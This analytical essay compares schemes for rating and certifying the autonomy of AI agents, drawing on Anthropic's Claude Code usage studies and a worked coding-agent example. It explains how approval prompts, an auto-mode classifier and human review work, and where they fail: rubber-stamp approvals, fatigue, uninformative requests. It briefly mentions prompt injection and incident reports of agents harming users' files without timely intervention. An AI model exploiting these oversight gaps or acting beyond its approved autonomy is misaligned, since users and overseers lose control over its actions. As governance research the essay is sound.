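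*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) expresses this kind of check mathematically. A record of a run, called a trace, is a sequence of states and actions, τ = ⟨s₀, a₀, …, sₙ⟩. The agent has an "operational envelope", which consists of its permitted actions Π, the domains Σ in which it may reason, a set of conditions Φ that must always hold, and a set of regulatory rules Γ. A trace complies only if all of these are true at every step i:

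- aᵢ ∈ Π, so the action is a permitted one.
- domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, so the agent is working in a permitted domain.
- φ(sᵢ) holds for every condition φ in Φ.
- γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds for every rule γ in Γ.

One bad step makes the whole trace fail, however good the final result. To test an autonomy ceiling, an evaluator could add a rule such as "if aᵢ is a payment, the user approved it before step i". Rules like this are easier to write for some scales than others. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A2 may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent external confirmation. A single payment without either would show that the agent had exceeded A2. It is harder to prove from one event that a user has gone from consultant to approver.

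*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* also requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy. This is sensible for safety tests, but showing that an agent stays within its certified level takes more evidence when that level is lower. A Level 1 certificate needs the most evidence because it rules out the behaviour of four higher levels. A Level 5 certificate places almost no limit on an agent's behaviour, since there is no higher level.

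No number of clean runs can prove that an agent will never exceed its ceiling. If an evaluator sees no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or up to 100 violations a day for a service that handles 10,000 daily requests. This limit applies only if the test runs resemble real use. If a developer can provide code that makes a violation impossible, that is much stronger evidence.

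### One approval short of a threshold

The assisted evaluation is poorly suited to certificates, but it could improve the tests that AI companies use to judge when a model has become dangerous. Feng and colleagues object that many corporate safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version), set thresholds by whether a system can autonomously complete certain tasks, such as AI research or earning revenue. They consider success or failure without help too crude a measure, as their example of the Level 4 agent that needs one approval to earn money illustrates.

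An assisted evaluation can identify agents that usually fail alone but succeed with a willing user. Suppose two agents each earn the target amount in 10% of unaided runs, well below the threshold, so they look equally safe. When a user may approve actions, one succeeds in 85% of runs and the other in 12%.

This objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than for loss of control. A criminal using an agent to commit fraud will approve its requests, so requiring approval provides no protection. If an agent pursues money or power against its user's wishes, a user who reads the request can refuse it. The difference is much smaller if the user approves everything without reading it.

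A certificate wouldn't solve this problem. The agent that needs one approval could have a valid Level 4 certificate, and a regulator who treated Level 4 as safe would repeat the mistake in the framework.

### How risk schemes use the levels

Companies that rate their own deployments in 2026 can use simpler methods than certificates. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) of the Responsible AI Institute borrow the five user roles for an online questionnaire. They intend ARC for risk officers, developers and regulators. The assessor enters the agent's industry and region, selects the user role that fits best and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, how sensitive its data is, how far its actions reach across other systems and whether people can reverse them.

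The result is one of three risk tiers. An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or its user is only an observer. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and into Tier 1 if every score is 1. Tier 1 agents need basic controls such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 3 agents need measures such as continuous monitoring and outside validation, and may need approval from the company's board.

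Liu and colleagues give illustrative ratings for typical agents:

| Type of agent | Level by user role | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Transactions | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool-using | 3 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomous | 5 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |

The decision-support system is in a higher tier than the transaction agent, even though its user keeps more control, because some decision-support systems handle regulated data such as medical records. This is reasonable for a risk rating, and it shows that a system's autonomy level may contribute little to its rating.

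The scoring rules reduce that contribution further. A Level 5 agent will usually score 3 on the autonomy dimension, which already puts it in Tier 3. The average has no effect, since it can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or more, and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2. The level could make a difference for an agent that plans everything but needs human approval for every action. That approval requirement gives it a score of 1 for autonomy, but it is Level 4 if planning determines the user's role. Liu and colleagues write that Levels 3 and 4 raise a borderline case from Tier 1 to Tier 2, but they don't define "borderline".

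ARC does not test the agent's behaviour, so the level is only as accurate as the assessor's description. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may reach different results and that a rating applies only to the time of assessment. They recommend reassessing an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Almost the same changes would invalidate a certificate, but repeating a questionnaire takes much less effort than repeating a private evaluation.

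They also advise users to assess specific systems rather than types of system. For example, they predict Tier 1 in one table for a tool that only suggests code, but their worked example of code autocomplete reaches Tier 2 because the tool remembers the session and may see confidential source code.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels based mostly on what a person has to authorise. It suggests that more senior people should approve deployments at higher levels. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, but he presents the scale for discussion and isn't sure it is worth developing.

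| Level | What the person does | Who might authorise the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Performs every action, using the AI's information | Not specified |
| 1: Assisted | Approves each action | Business owner |
| 2: Supervised | Approves a plan or batch of actions | Manager and security team |
| 3: Conditional | Sets boundaries and handles cases outside them | Formal review board |
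| 4: High autonomy | Watches for anomalies and intervenes | Executives |
| 5: Full autonomy | Provides only strategic oversight | Nobody yet, since he considers it unsuitable for companies |

An agent that asks before every step is clearly Level 1 on this scale, though it is hard to place among the five user roles. The scale also distinguishes approving a whole plan from approving each action in it. But it has no level for a user who shares the work with the agent, because the user's job at every level above 0 is to authorise or supervise.

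Reavis says his scale is for individual systems, but Level 3 makes sense only for a deployment. His examples of Level 3 boundaries include letting an agent change development systems but not live ones, and letting it approve expenses of up to $1,000. Another company could run the same software with a limit of $50,000. Both deployments would be Level 3, so a reader would need to know the boundaries as well as the level to judge the risk.

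He insists that software must enforce the boundaries. If a policy restricts an agent to development systems but the agent's password also works on live ones, the policy offers little protection. Enforcing boundaries in software would also make ceilings easier to verify. At Level 1, an auditor could examine the component that holds each action until a person approves it, and try to get an unapproved action past it.

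Reavis also asks whether a system should have different levels for different actions, and whether an agent at Level 3 should drop to Level 1 during a security incident. Either change would make the level more accurate but harder to state on a certificate, because the level would become a rule, such as "Level 3 for refunds under $100, Level 1 for everything else and during incidents".

Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) set out another scale, in which an agent earns its level inside one organisation. It starts as an "Intern" that can only observe and report. A "Junior" acts only with approval, a "Senior" acts and then notifies people, and a "Principal" works autonomously within its domain. To be promoted, an agent has to pass checks on its performance, security, business value and incident record, and get approval from named people. It must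 spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it could become a Principal after 14 weeks. Any significant incident at that level triggers automatic demotion.

One condition for promotion from Junior to Senior is that people accept more than 95% of the agent's recommendations. This is weak evidence if they approve recommendations without reading them. The agent could then gain the right to act without approval partly because nobody had checked its work.

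*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents that depend less on people's approval. An agent gets a level for one class of task when it meets the requirements on a set of tests. It loses the level automatically if a metric crosses a threshold in repeated tests or real use, for example after a model upgrade. A certificate, by contrast, lapses when the configuration changes, even if the agent behaves the same. Repeating the tests before an upgraded agent is deployed could catch a problem in time, but evidence from real use arrives only after the agent has started to cause trouble. Rating each class of task separately also requires more ratings. With five classes, the support agent's 36 configurations would need 180.

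### Who issues autonomy certificates

No organisation appears to issue the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, although a small or private scheme may exist. The nearest equivalent is AIUC-1, a certification for companies that sell AI agents. Testers try to make an agent misbehave (adversarial testing), and BSI, a British standards and certification organisation, audits the company's controls.

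AIUC-1 covers some of the behaviour that a ceiling test would check. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* lists "unauthorized AI agent actions" among the risks the scheme addresses, along with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an agent. According to the article, the scheme is too new for anybody to know what a certificate is worth. A certificate that an agent resists unauthorised actions also doesn't specify its user's role, since a well-secured agent can be at any level.

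Other offers resemble the proposal less. Accenture, a consulting company, advertises "maturity-based autonomy labeling" for certified agents in its own gallery, so the label comes from the vendor rather than a third party. The website Agent Certified offers scored certification for agents in professional use, but its standing is unclear.

The Cloud Security Alliance could plausibly issue autonomy certificates because it already runs an assurance programme, STAR for AI. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Alliance announced an annex to that programme on catastrophic risk in April 2026. Reavis has suggested connecting his autonomy levels to the Alliance's other frameworks if members are interested. But he lists as open questions how an autonomy level would be audited and what evidence would demonstrate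 compliance.

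## Levels given to products, and records of use

People usually choose an agent by its product name, so they tend to ask how autonomous the product is. A product's level is easy to publish and look up, and there are far fewer products than deployments. But one product may have several modes, and its customers can change its settings.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The index has 45 entries for each product, covering details such as its developer, tools and safety tests. One entry gives the product's autonomy level on the scale of five user roles. Kevin Feng, who led the work on that scale, also worked on the index.

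### Rating products from their documents

Staufer and colleagues took the levels from public material, such as manuals, company websites, demonstrations and policies. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked at the interface. They didn't test how any agent behaved, and for open-source products they read the documentation rather than the code. The developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

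Seven of the researchers filled in the index, and at least one other person checked each entry. The checkers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, or under 3%. This is weak evidence that raters would agree about autonomy, because most entries cover other topics and the checkers reviewed existing answers instead of rating the products from scratch.

A product had to reach at least Level 2 to qualify for the index. Staufer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade A.3, which describes a system that can do most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. The two conditions differ, because an agent that works mostly alone and contacts its user only about critical decisions fits A.3, but its user is closer to an approver, at Level 4, than to a collaborator, at Level 2.

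Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT mostly run at Levels 1 to 3 because they carry out one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, run at Levels 4 and 5. Users can't easily steer two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, until they finish. Business platforms, on which companies build their own agents, run at Levels 1 and 2 during set-up and often at Levels 3 to 5 in live use, when an event such as a new email can start the agent.

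Individual products can cover much of the scale:

| Product | Type | Level | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chat | 1–4 | Has a planning mode and a mode that approves actions automatically |
| ChatGPT Agent | Chat | 2–4 | Acts on websites, but asks before sensitive steps such as paying |
| Perplexity Comet | Browser | 4–5 | Proceeds alone once the user has made a request |
| HubSpot Breeze | Business platform | 1–3 in set-up, 5 in live use | Can start by itself when data changes |

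The two levels for a business platform describe different pieces of software. The low level describes the AI assistant that helps an employee set up a new agent, while the employee decides what should trigger the agent and what it may do. The high level describes the finished agent, which may later run without anybody present. An employee's close involvement in building an agent is therefore not evidence of how closely anybody supervises it afterwards.

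Staufer and colleagues rated these platforms by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so the ratings don't measure how a typical customer uses them. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but it gets a Level 5 because a customer can let automatically triggered agents work without approval.

### What documents can establish

A range is more accurate than a single number for a product with several modes, but it isn't much use to someone about to start work, because "Levels 1 to 4" rules out only Level 5. A separate level for each mode would give users the information they need, as the separate levels for a car's driving features do.

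Even then, raters could disagree about a mode's level. Staufer and colleagues compare Claude Code's planning mode to a simple chatbot, which explains the low end of its range. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit and approve, and the user can intervene while the agent carries it out. On the scale of user roles, an agent that drafts an editable plan is closer to Level 2.

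Documents are good evidence of the controls a product offers and their default settings, but weaker evidence that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others, including HubSpot Breeze and the automation platform n8n, can act autonomously without any documented way to stop them. Even Level 5 requires an off-switch, so an agent without one wouldn't qualify for any of the five levels. But a product may have a stop button that its manual doesn't mention, so the index distinguishes "none found" from "none".

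Only records of use, not manuals, can show how many customers use each mode and whether the agent asks its users questions as often as the developer intended.

### How long Claude Code works without stopping

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The other is its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude models. Anthropic can examine individual tool calls made through the API but can't reliably connect them into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

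Anthropic uses "autonomy" to mean how independently an agent operates of human direction and oversight. In its account, autonomy depends on the product's design, the model's behaviour and the user's oversight, so it is a property of a deployment. Feng and colleagues treat it as depending only on the product's design.

The main measure is the length of a turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

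Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy because it measures how long the user left the agent to work, but not who decided what it should do. A faster model, or an agent that divides a job among several helpers, may finish the same work sooner without the user doing any more. An agent that works for 40 minutes may be following a plan in which the user specified every step.

### Why the longest turns grew

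Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only reason for the rise. The longest turns grew fairly steadily across model releases. If ability alone determined their length, they would have jumped at each release and changed little in between, so something else was probably changing too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent, that people gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the company kept improving the product around the model.

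This argument is evidence against capability as the sole and immediate cause, but a better model could also have a gradual effect. Users may take weeks to switch to it or to discover that they can give it longer jobs. The chart shows a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over only about a week. A better model might also finish old tasks faster while making new, longer ones possible, and these effects could partly cancel out. The smooth rise is therefore not enough to determine how much of the growth came from capability.

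The mix of users also affects the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic offers as one explanation for the later fall. Suppose existing users produce a million turns, of which 1,000 last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all short, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long and the percentile drops, even though nobody has changed how they work. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

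Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That comparison provides little support because METR's figure measures how long a person would need, and a model might do the same task in minutes. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

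Its evidence from its own staff is more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, even though the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But this doesn't establish that staff could have intervened even less without losing anything, which an overhang would require.

### The role offered and the role taken

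The role a product offers depends on its controls and settings, while the role a user takes is what they do in a session. The two roles can differ when a product offers several at once, or when a user has a power but doesn't use it.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The same product could therefore require approval for every action or for none, depending on the user's settings.

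Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who turns off approvals isn't necessarily an observer.

There are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Everyone starts with manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting that never suited them. The users at the two ends of the chart may also be different kinds of people. The data includes only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. Such heavy users might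 have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

Fatigue, like trust, could lead users to turn off approvals. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more demanding to monitor coding agents were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. In 59% of responses about what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, developers mentioned firm limits on agents, visible actions or reversible changes. A record that approvals are off doesn't show whether the user had any of those assurances.

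Records of use also don't always show whether the user is watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring the agent as it works, and reviewing the result. An interruption is evidence of monitoring, but a user who watches every step and is satisfied leaves much the same record as one who isn't watching.

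The user's role can also change during a session under a single setting, depending on what the agent asks for. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. In those cases the user acts as a consultant. It stopped to get passwords or other access in another 12% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%, which are the usual reasons for contacting an approver at Level 4.

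Some users want this variety. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, includes a survey in which developers rejected a uniform level of control. The same programmer might want strict oversight of some files and very little of others. Anthropic's chat products already let users vary control by action, so a user can let Claude read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

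### Who makes the decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring the user's role. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

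Given these figures, the approval setting may be a poor measure of the user's role. Staufer and colleagues put the upper end of Claude Code's range at Level 4 because of automatic approval. But a user who turns approvals off may still do most of the planning, which a Level 4 user leaves to the agent. The averages combine sessions with and without automatic approval, so they don't show how common this is, though a breakdown by setting would.

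The amount of work the agent does between prompts isn't a reliable substitute either. As expected, Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. But it also took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the task and only five for novices. An expert can give an instruction precise enough to keep the agent working for a long time while still deciding what the work should be.

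Anthropic's study left out non-interactive use, in which another program or a schedule may start the agent, although it makes up a substantial share of activity. Users are probably least involved in such use, so the study may understate how often people act only as observers.

### A check from outside the company

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. These developers may not be typical, because they work on public projects and adopted the logging tool early. Still, people outside Anthropic can use the records to look for the same patterns.

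| Measure in Claude Code | Anthropic's February study | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| How often the agent asks for clarification | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

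Both datasets contain mostly short turns and a few very long ones, but they differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. The samples cover different people and dates, and the researchers may have classified stops differently, so the comparison doesn't show which result is more typical. Still, questions from the agent were rare among these developers, which weakens Anthropic's claim that such questions are an important form of oversight in practice.

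Baumann and colleagues also counted the corrections, rejections and failure reports that users made after a turn had ended. These followed roughly 46% of prompts, or about 50% with interruptions included. Counting only interruptions would make users look far less involved.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user finally saved to the project. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, so a user can leave all the writing to an agent and still direct the work. Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the pushback, so the exact percentages depend on how accurate the labels are.

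### When the default changes

Claude Code's default has changed since the index and the February study. By default, the agent originally asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode, first offered as an option, lets software decide whether to approve these actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). People who had already set a different default kept it.

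In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user's role can therefore change partway through a job without anyone changing a setting, and a person who expected to be left alone may have to start approving commands.

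The index could still list the product at Levels 1 to 4 after this change, because the old modes are still available. But for a new customer who never opens the settings, software now handles most approvals.

The new default also moved the product closer to what many users were already doing. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they received, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate could mean that most commands were harmless, that users weren't reading the requests, or both. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that reviewing a plan gives users more influence over the work than approving individual commands, though they can refuse either. All of these figures come from Anthropic's explanation of why it changed the default.

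### Agents that other companies build

Through its API, Anthropic can observe a wider range of agents in less detail. In February it analysed 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of them for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

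Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks on whether a system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while calls to move reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores compare kinds of action and can't be converted into user roles. An agent's calls within the same job might get both low and high scores.

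The estimates of human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the classifications, it found that Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, for example because a program had passed on a person's message for analysis, which would make the estimates too high. But a customer's employees might review an agent's work in software that Anthropic can't see, which would make them too low. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real use. The sample over-represents agents that make many calls, and it includes only agents that run on Anthropic's models.

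According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), neither of two public databases of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, records the autonomy level at which an agent was running. When the researchers coded incidents themselves, they classed the agent as highly autonomous in 54 of the 60 cases in which nobody intervened in time, but in only 5 of 54 cases of unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. They don't treat these figures as estimates of how common such harms are. An entry that names only the product can't be used for this comparison, because it doesn't show whether the user was approving each command or had turned approvals off.

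## One agent rated on every scale

Suppose a company installs a coding agent for one of its programmers. She describes a bug, and the agent plans a repair, edits files and runs commands until the tests pass or it has taken 200 steps. It works in a container with ordinary internet access. It has no production credentials, the passwords and keys needed to change the live service that customers use. It asks her permission before every command, including any that edits a file, and she can only answer yes or no. Her screen shows each command and its output, and she can stop the agent at any time. If the agent gets stuck, it stops and reports what went wrong instead of asking for help.

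Suppose also that a third party has issued an autonomy certificate for this configuration, with approvals switched on.

### The starting ratings

| Scheme | Rule applied | Rating | Other rating the source allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User role | Who plans, and what the user can do | Level 4 | Level 1, if frequent approval decides |
| Program control | Whether the model writes and runs new code | Fully autonomous | Multi-step, if the container counts as a constraint |
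| Code inspection: actions | Whether the agent can run any code | Higher autonomy | None |
| Code inspection: environment | What the container restricts | Middle | Lower, by the list of code settings |
| Code inspection: orchestration | Whether the order of steps is fixed or limited | Middle | None |
| Code inspection: human involvement | When the agent consults the user | Lower autonomy | None |
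| Code inspection: observability | What the user can see | Lower autonomy | None |
| Morris: capability | Performance compared with skilled people | Competent | Depends on the tests |
| Morris: autonomy | Who leads the work | Level 4 | Level 2, by the nearest example |
| Certificate | Highest level this configuration may reach | Level 4 | Level 1, as for user role |

The user-role level is 4 because the programmer approves actions but plans nothing. The certificate uses the same five levels, as Feng and colleagues proposed, so Level 1 remains possible for both.

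*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five levels of program control as Hugging Face's essay and leaves the same question open. The coding agent belongs in the top row of its table because it writes and runs new code, but it belongs at least one level lower if the container counts as a constraint.

For code inspection, suppose the rater reads the agent's code and the programmer's saved settings, and uses the grades that Cihon and colleagues wrote for AutoGen. Four of the five grades are straightforward, but the paper gives two rules for the environment. In the description of the grades, a container with internet access gets the middle grade. In the list of code settings, a container gets the middle grade only if the developer has configured a browser, and the lower grade otherwise. The coding agent has a plain container and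 no configured browser, so the two rules give it different grades. The description is the better guide, because an agent with internet access can send data out of the container without a browser.

The capability rating requires tests. Suppose the agent outperforms 60% of professional programmers on a set of repair tasks. It would then be a Competent narrow system.

The autonomy scale from Morris and colleagues is harder to apply. They list "accelerating computer programming with a code-generating model" as an example of Level 2, where the AI acts only when a human calls on it. Level 4, where the AI leads with human guidance, fits this agent better because the programmer called on it once and it has led the work ever since. However, the programmer's yes-or-no answers provide little guidance.

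### Changing one thing at a time

Each column of the next table shows the original agent with one change. "Open" means the source supports more than one answer.

| Rating | Automatic approval | Production credentials | Stronger model | Fixed order of steps | Approval without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User role | 4 → 5 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Program control | Stays | Open | Stays | Open | Stays |
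| Code inspection | Human involvement: lower → higher | Stays | Stays | Orchestration: middle → lower | Stays |
| Morris: capability | Stays | Stays | Competent → Expert | Needs new tests | Stays |
| Morris: autonomy | Open: 4 or 5 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Certificate | Lapses, or the agent exceeds it | Lapses | Lapses | Probably lapses | Stays valid |

When the programmer switches on automatic approval, the agent stops contacting her between the request and the result. She becomes an observer, so the user-role level of her installation rises to 5. A rater who had placed it at Level 1 before the change would record a rise of four levels.

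The program-control level doesn't change, because the model makes the same decisions as before.

In code inspection, the agent's grade for human involvement moves from one end of the scale to the other, but only because the rater can see the programmer's settings. A rater who had only the source code would see that the agent can run either way. On Morris's scale, the agent reaches Level 5 only if full autonomy just means that nobody intervenes, because switching off the agent's questions doesn't show that it knows when to ask them.

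Whether the certificate stays valid depends on whether the approval setting is one of the agent's technical specifications. Feng and colleagues list the model, prompts and tools as examples of specifications but don't mention settings. If the setting counts, changing it makes the certificate lapse. Otherwise the certificate stays valid while the agent runs at Level 5, above its certified maximum of Level 4, and a developer who looked up the certificate would have no reason to suspect this. An issuer could prevent this by treating the setting as part of the agent. An agent that any user can switch to Level 5 would then need a Level 5 certificate, unless the developer removed the setting from the certified version.

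With production credentials, the agent could delete customer records or shut down the service with one bad command. Only the certificate clearly changes. The programmer's role is the same because she still approves every command. The middle environment grade still applies because the container protects the computer it runs on, even though the agent can now do damage elsewhere. A rater might not notice the credentials, since companies often store them outside the code.

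Whether the program-control rating changes depends on how the rater first chose it. The credentials make the container less of a constraint, so a rater who had chosen a lower level because of the container might now raise it. A rater who followed the table had already chosen the top level. The certificate lapses because the live service is now part of the agent's environment.

**A stronger model.** If the new model outperforms 92% of professional programmers on the repair tasks, the capability rating rises to Expert. The certificate also changes, but everything else in the table stays the same. The orchestration code holds every command until the programmer answers, so a better model can't reduce her role. Cihon and colleagues' five grades don't change because they leave out attributes of the model. Morris's autonomy level stays at 4 because nobody has changed who leads the work.

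The certificate lapses even though the approval mechanism works exactly as before. The company's agent is then uncertified until the developer renews the certificate.

Suppose the developer replaces the agent's free planning with a fixed script: reproduce the bug, write a test, edit the code, run the tests once and stop. The programmer still only approves commands. The plan now comes from the developer instead of the model, but Feng and colleagues define an agent as the whole software system, including the orchestration code. Under that definition, the agent still supplies the plan and the programmer is still an approver.

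The orchestration grade falls, as it should under the rules for code inspection. The program-control rating again depends on the definition. By the table's wording, the agent is still fully autonomous, even though the developer has taken over a good deal of control, because the model writes a new repair each time and the program runs it. If the container had kept the agent at the multi-step level, its rating now drops to tool call, because the model no longer decides whether to continue.

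The agent's capability rating needs new tests, since the script might prevent wasted steps on ordinary bugs but fail on unusual ones. The certificate probably lapses too. Feng and colleagues don't list orchestration code among their examples of specifications, but leaving it out would be odd, since it determines what the agent does next.

### Approval without reading

If the programmer starts approving commands without reading them, every rating in the table stays the same, because she can still reject a command in the interface, the code still waits for her answer, and the certified configuration hasn't changed. But the agent now runs almost exactly as it would under automatic approval, which raised two ratings and might have raised a third.

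An observer could argue that the agent's autonomy level on Morris's scale has risen to 5, since the user no longer contributes any guidance. That argument would need evidence from the session, such as a log entry showing that she approved a 400-character command within a second of its appearing, too fast to have read it. Slower approvals prove less, because she may have been away from the screen.

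Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent take any action without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything its code contains. People chose to make these reports, so the counts don't show how often approvals fail in general. The reports do show that an approval can be worthless because the user wasn't paying attention or because the request was uninformative, and a log that records only "yes" doesn't distinguish the two.

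A programmer who checks the finished code line by line may still approve the commands that produced it without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take. Earlier research on warnings suggests that people pay less attention to them as they accumulate, so a programmer who starts a job as an approver may be closer to an observer by the fifth hour.

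### The same name at different levels

Several scales run from 1 to 5 and share some level names, so readers may try to convert one into another. Lassiter and Bent reproduce four autonomy scales in successive tables, and three of the scales have numbered levels. They omit the lowest level from two of these, the one by Morris and the one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, so all three appear to have the same five numbers.

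| Number | Morris: role of the AI | Feng: role of the user | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: tasks the system can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator | A single task |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | A range of tasks |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | The majority of tasks |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | All tasks |

The "consultant" is the AI at Morris's Level 2 but the user at Feng's Level 3. At Morris's Level 2, the human leads and calls on the AI for help, as an operator does at Feng's Level 1. At Feng's Level 3, the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise, which matches Morris's Level 4. So a manager who orders a "consultant-level" agent might expect software that gives advice on request, but receive software that runs the project and asks her staff for advice.

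"Collaborator" causes less trouble, because if the AI is a collaborator then so is the human. Morris's Level 3 and Feng's Level 2 both use the name, and they describe much the same arrangement, in which the human and the AI share the planning and the work.

A conversion table based on the definitions would still fail. The agent leads at both Feng's Level 3, where the user is a consultant, and Level 4, where the user is an approver, so both correspond roughly to Morris's Level 4. Somebody who knew only that an agent was at Morris's Level 4 couldn't tell whether its user would discuss the plan or just approve actions. The coding agent is at Level 4 on both scales by coincidence. A research agent that asked its user which sources to trust would be at Morris's Level 4 and Feng's Level 3.

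The OECD's grades, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce, add another apparent contradiction. "Low-action autonomy" and "Level 4 out of 5" both correctly describe the coding agent.

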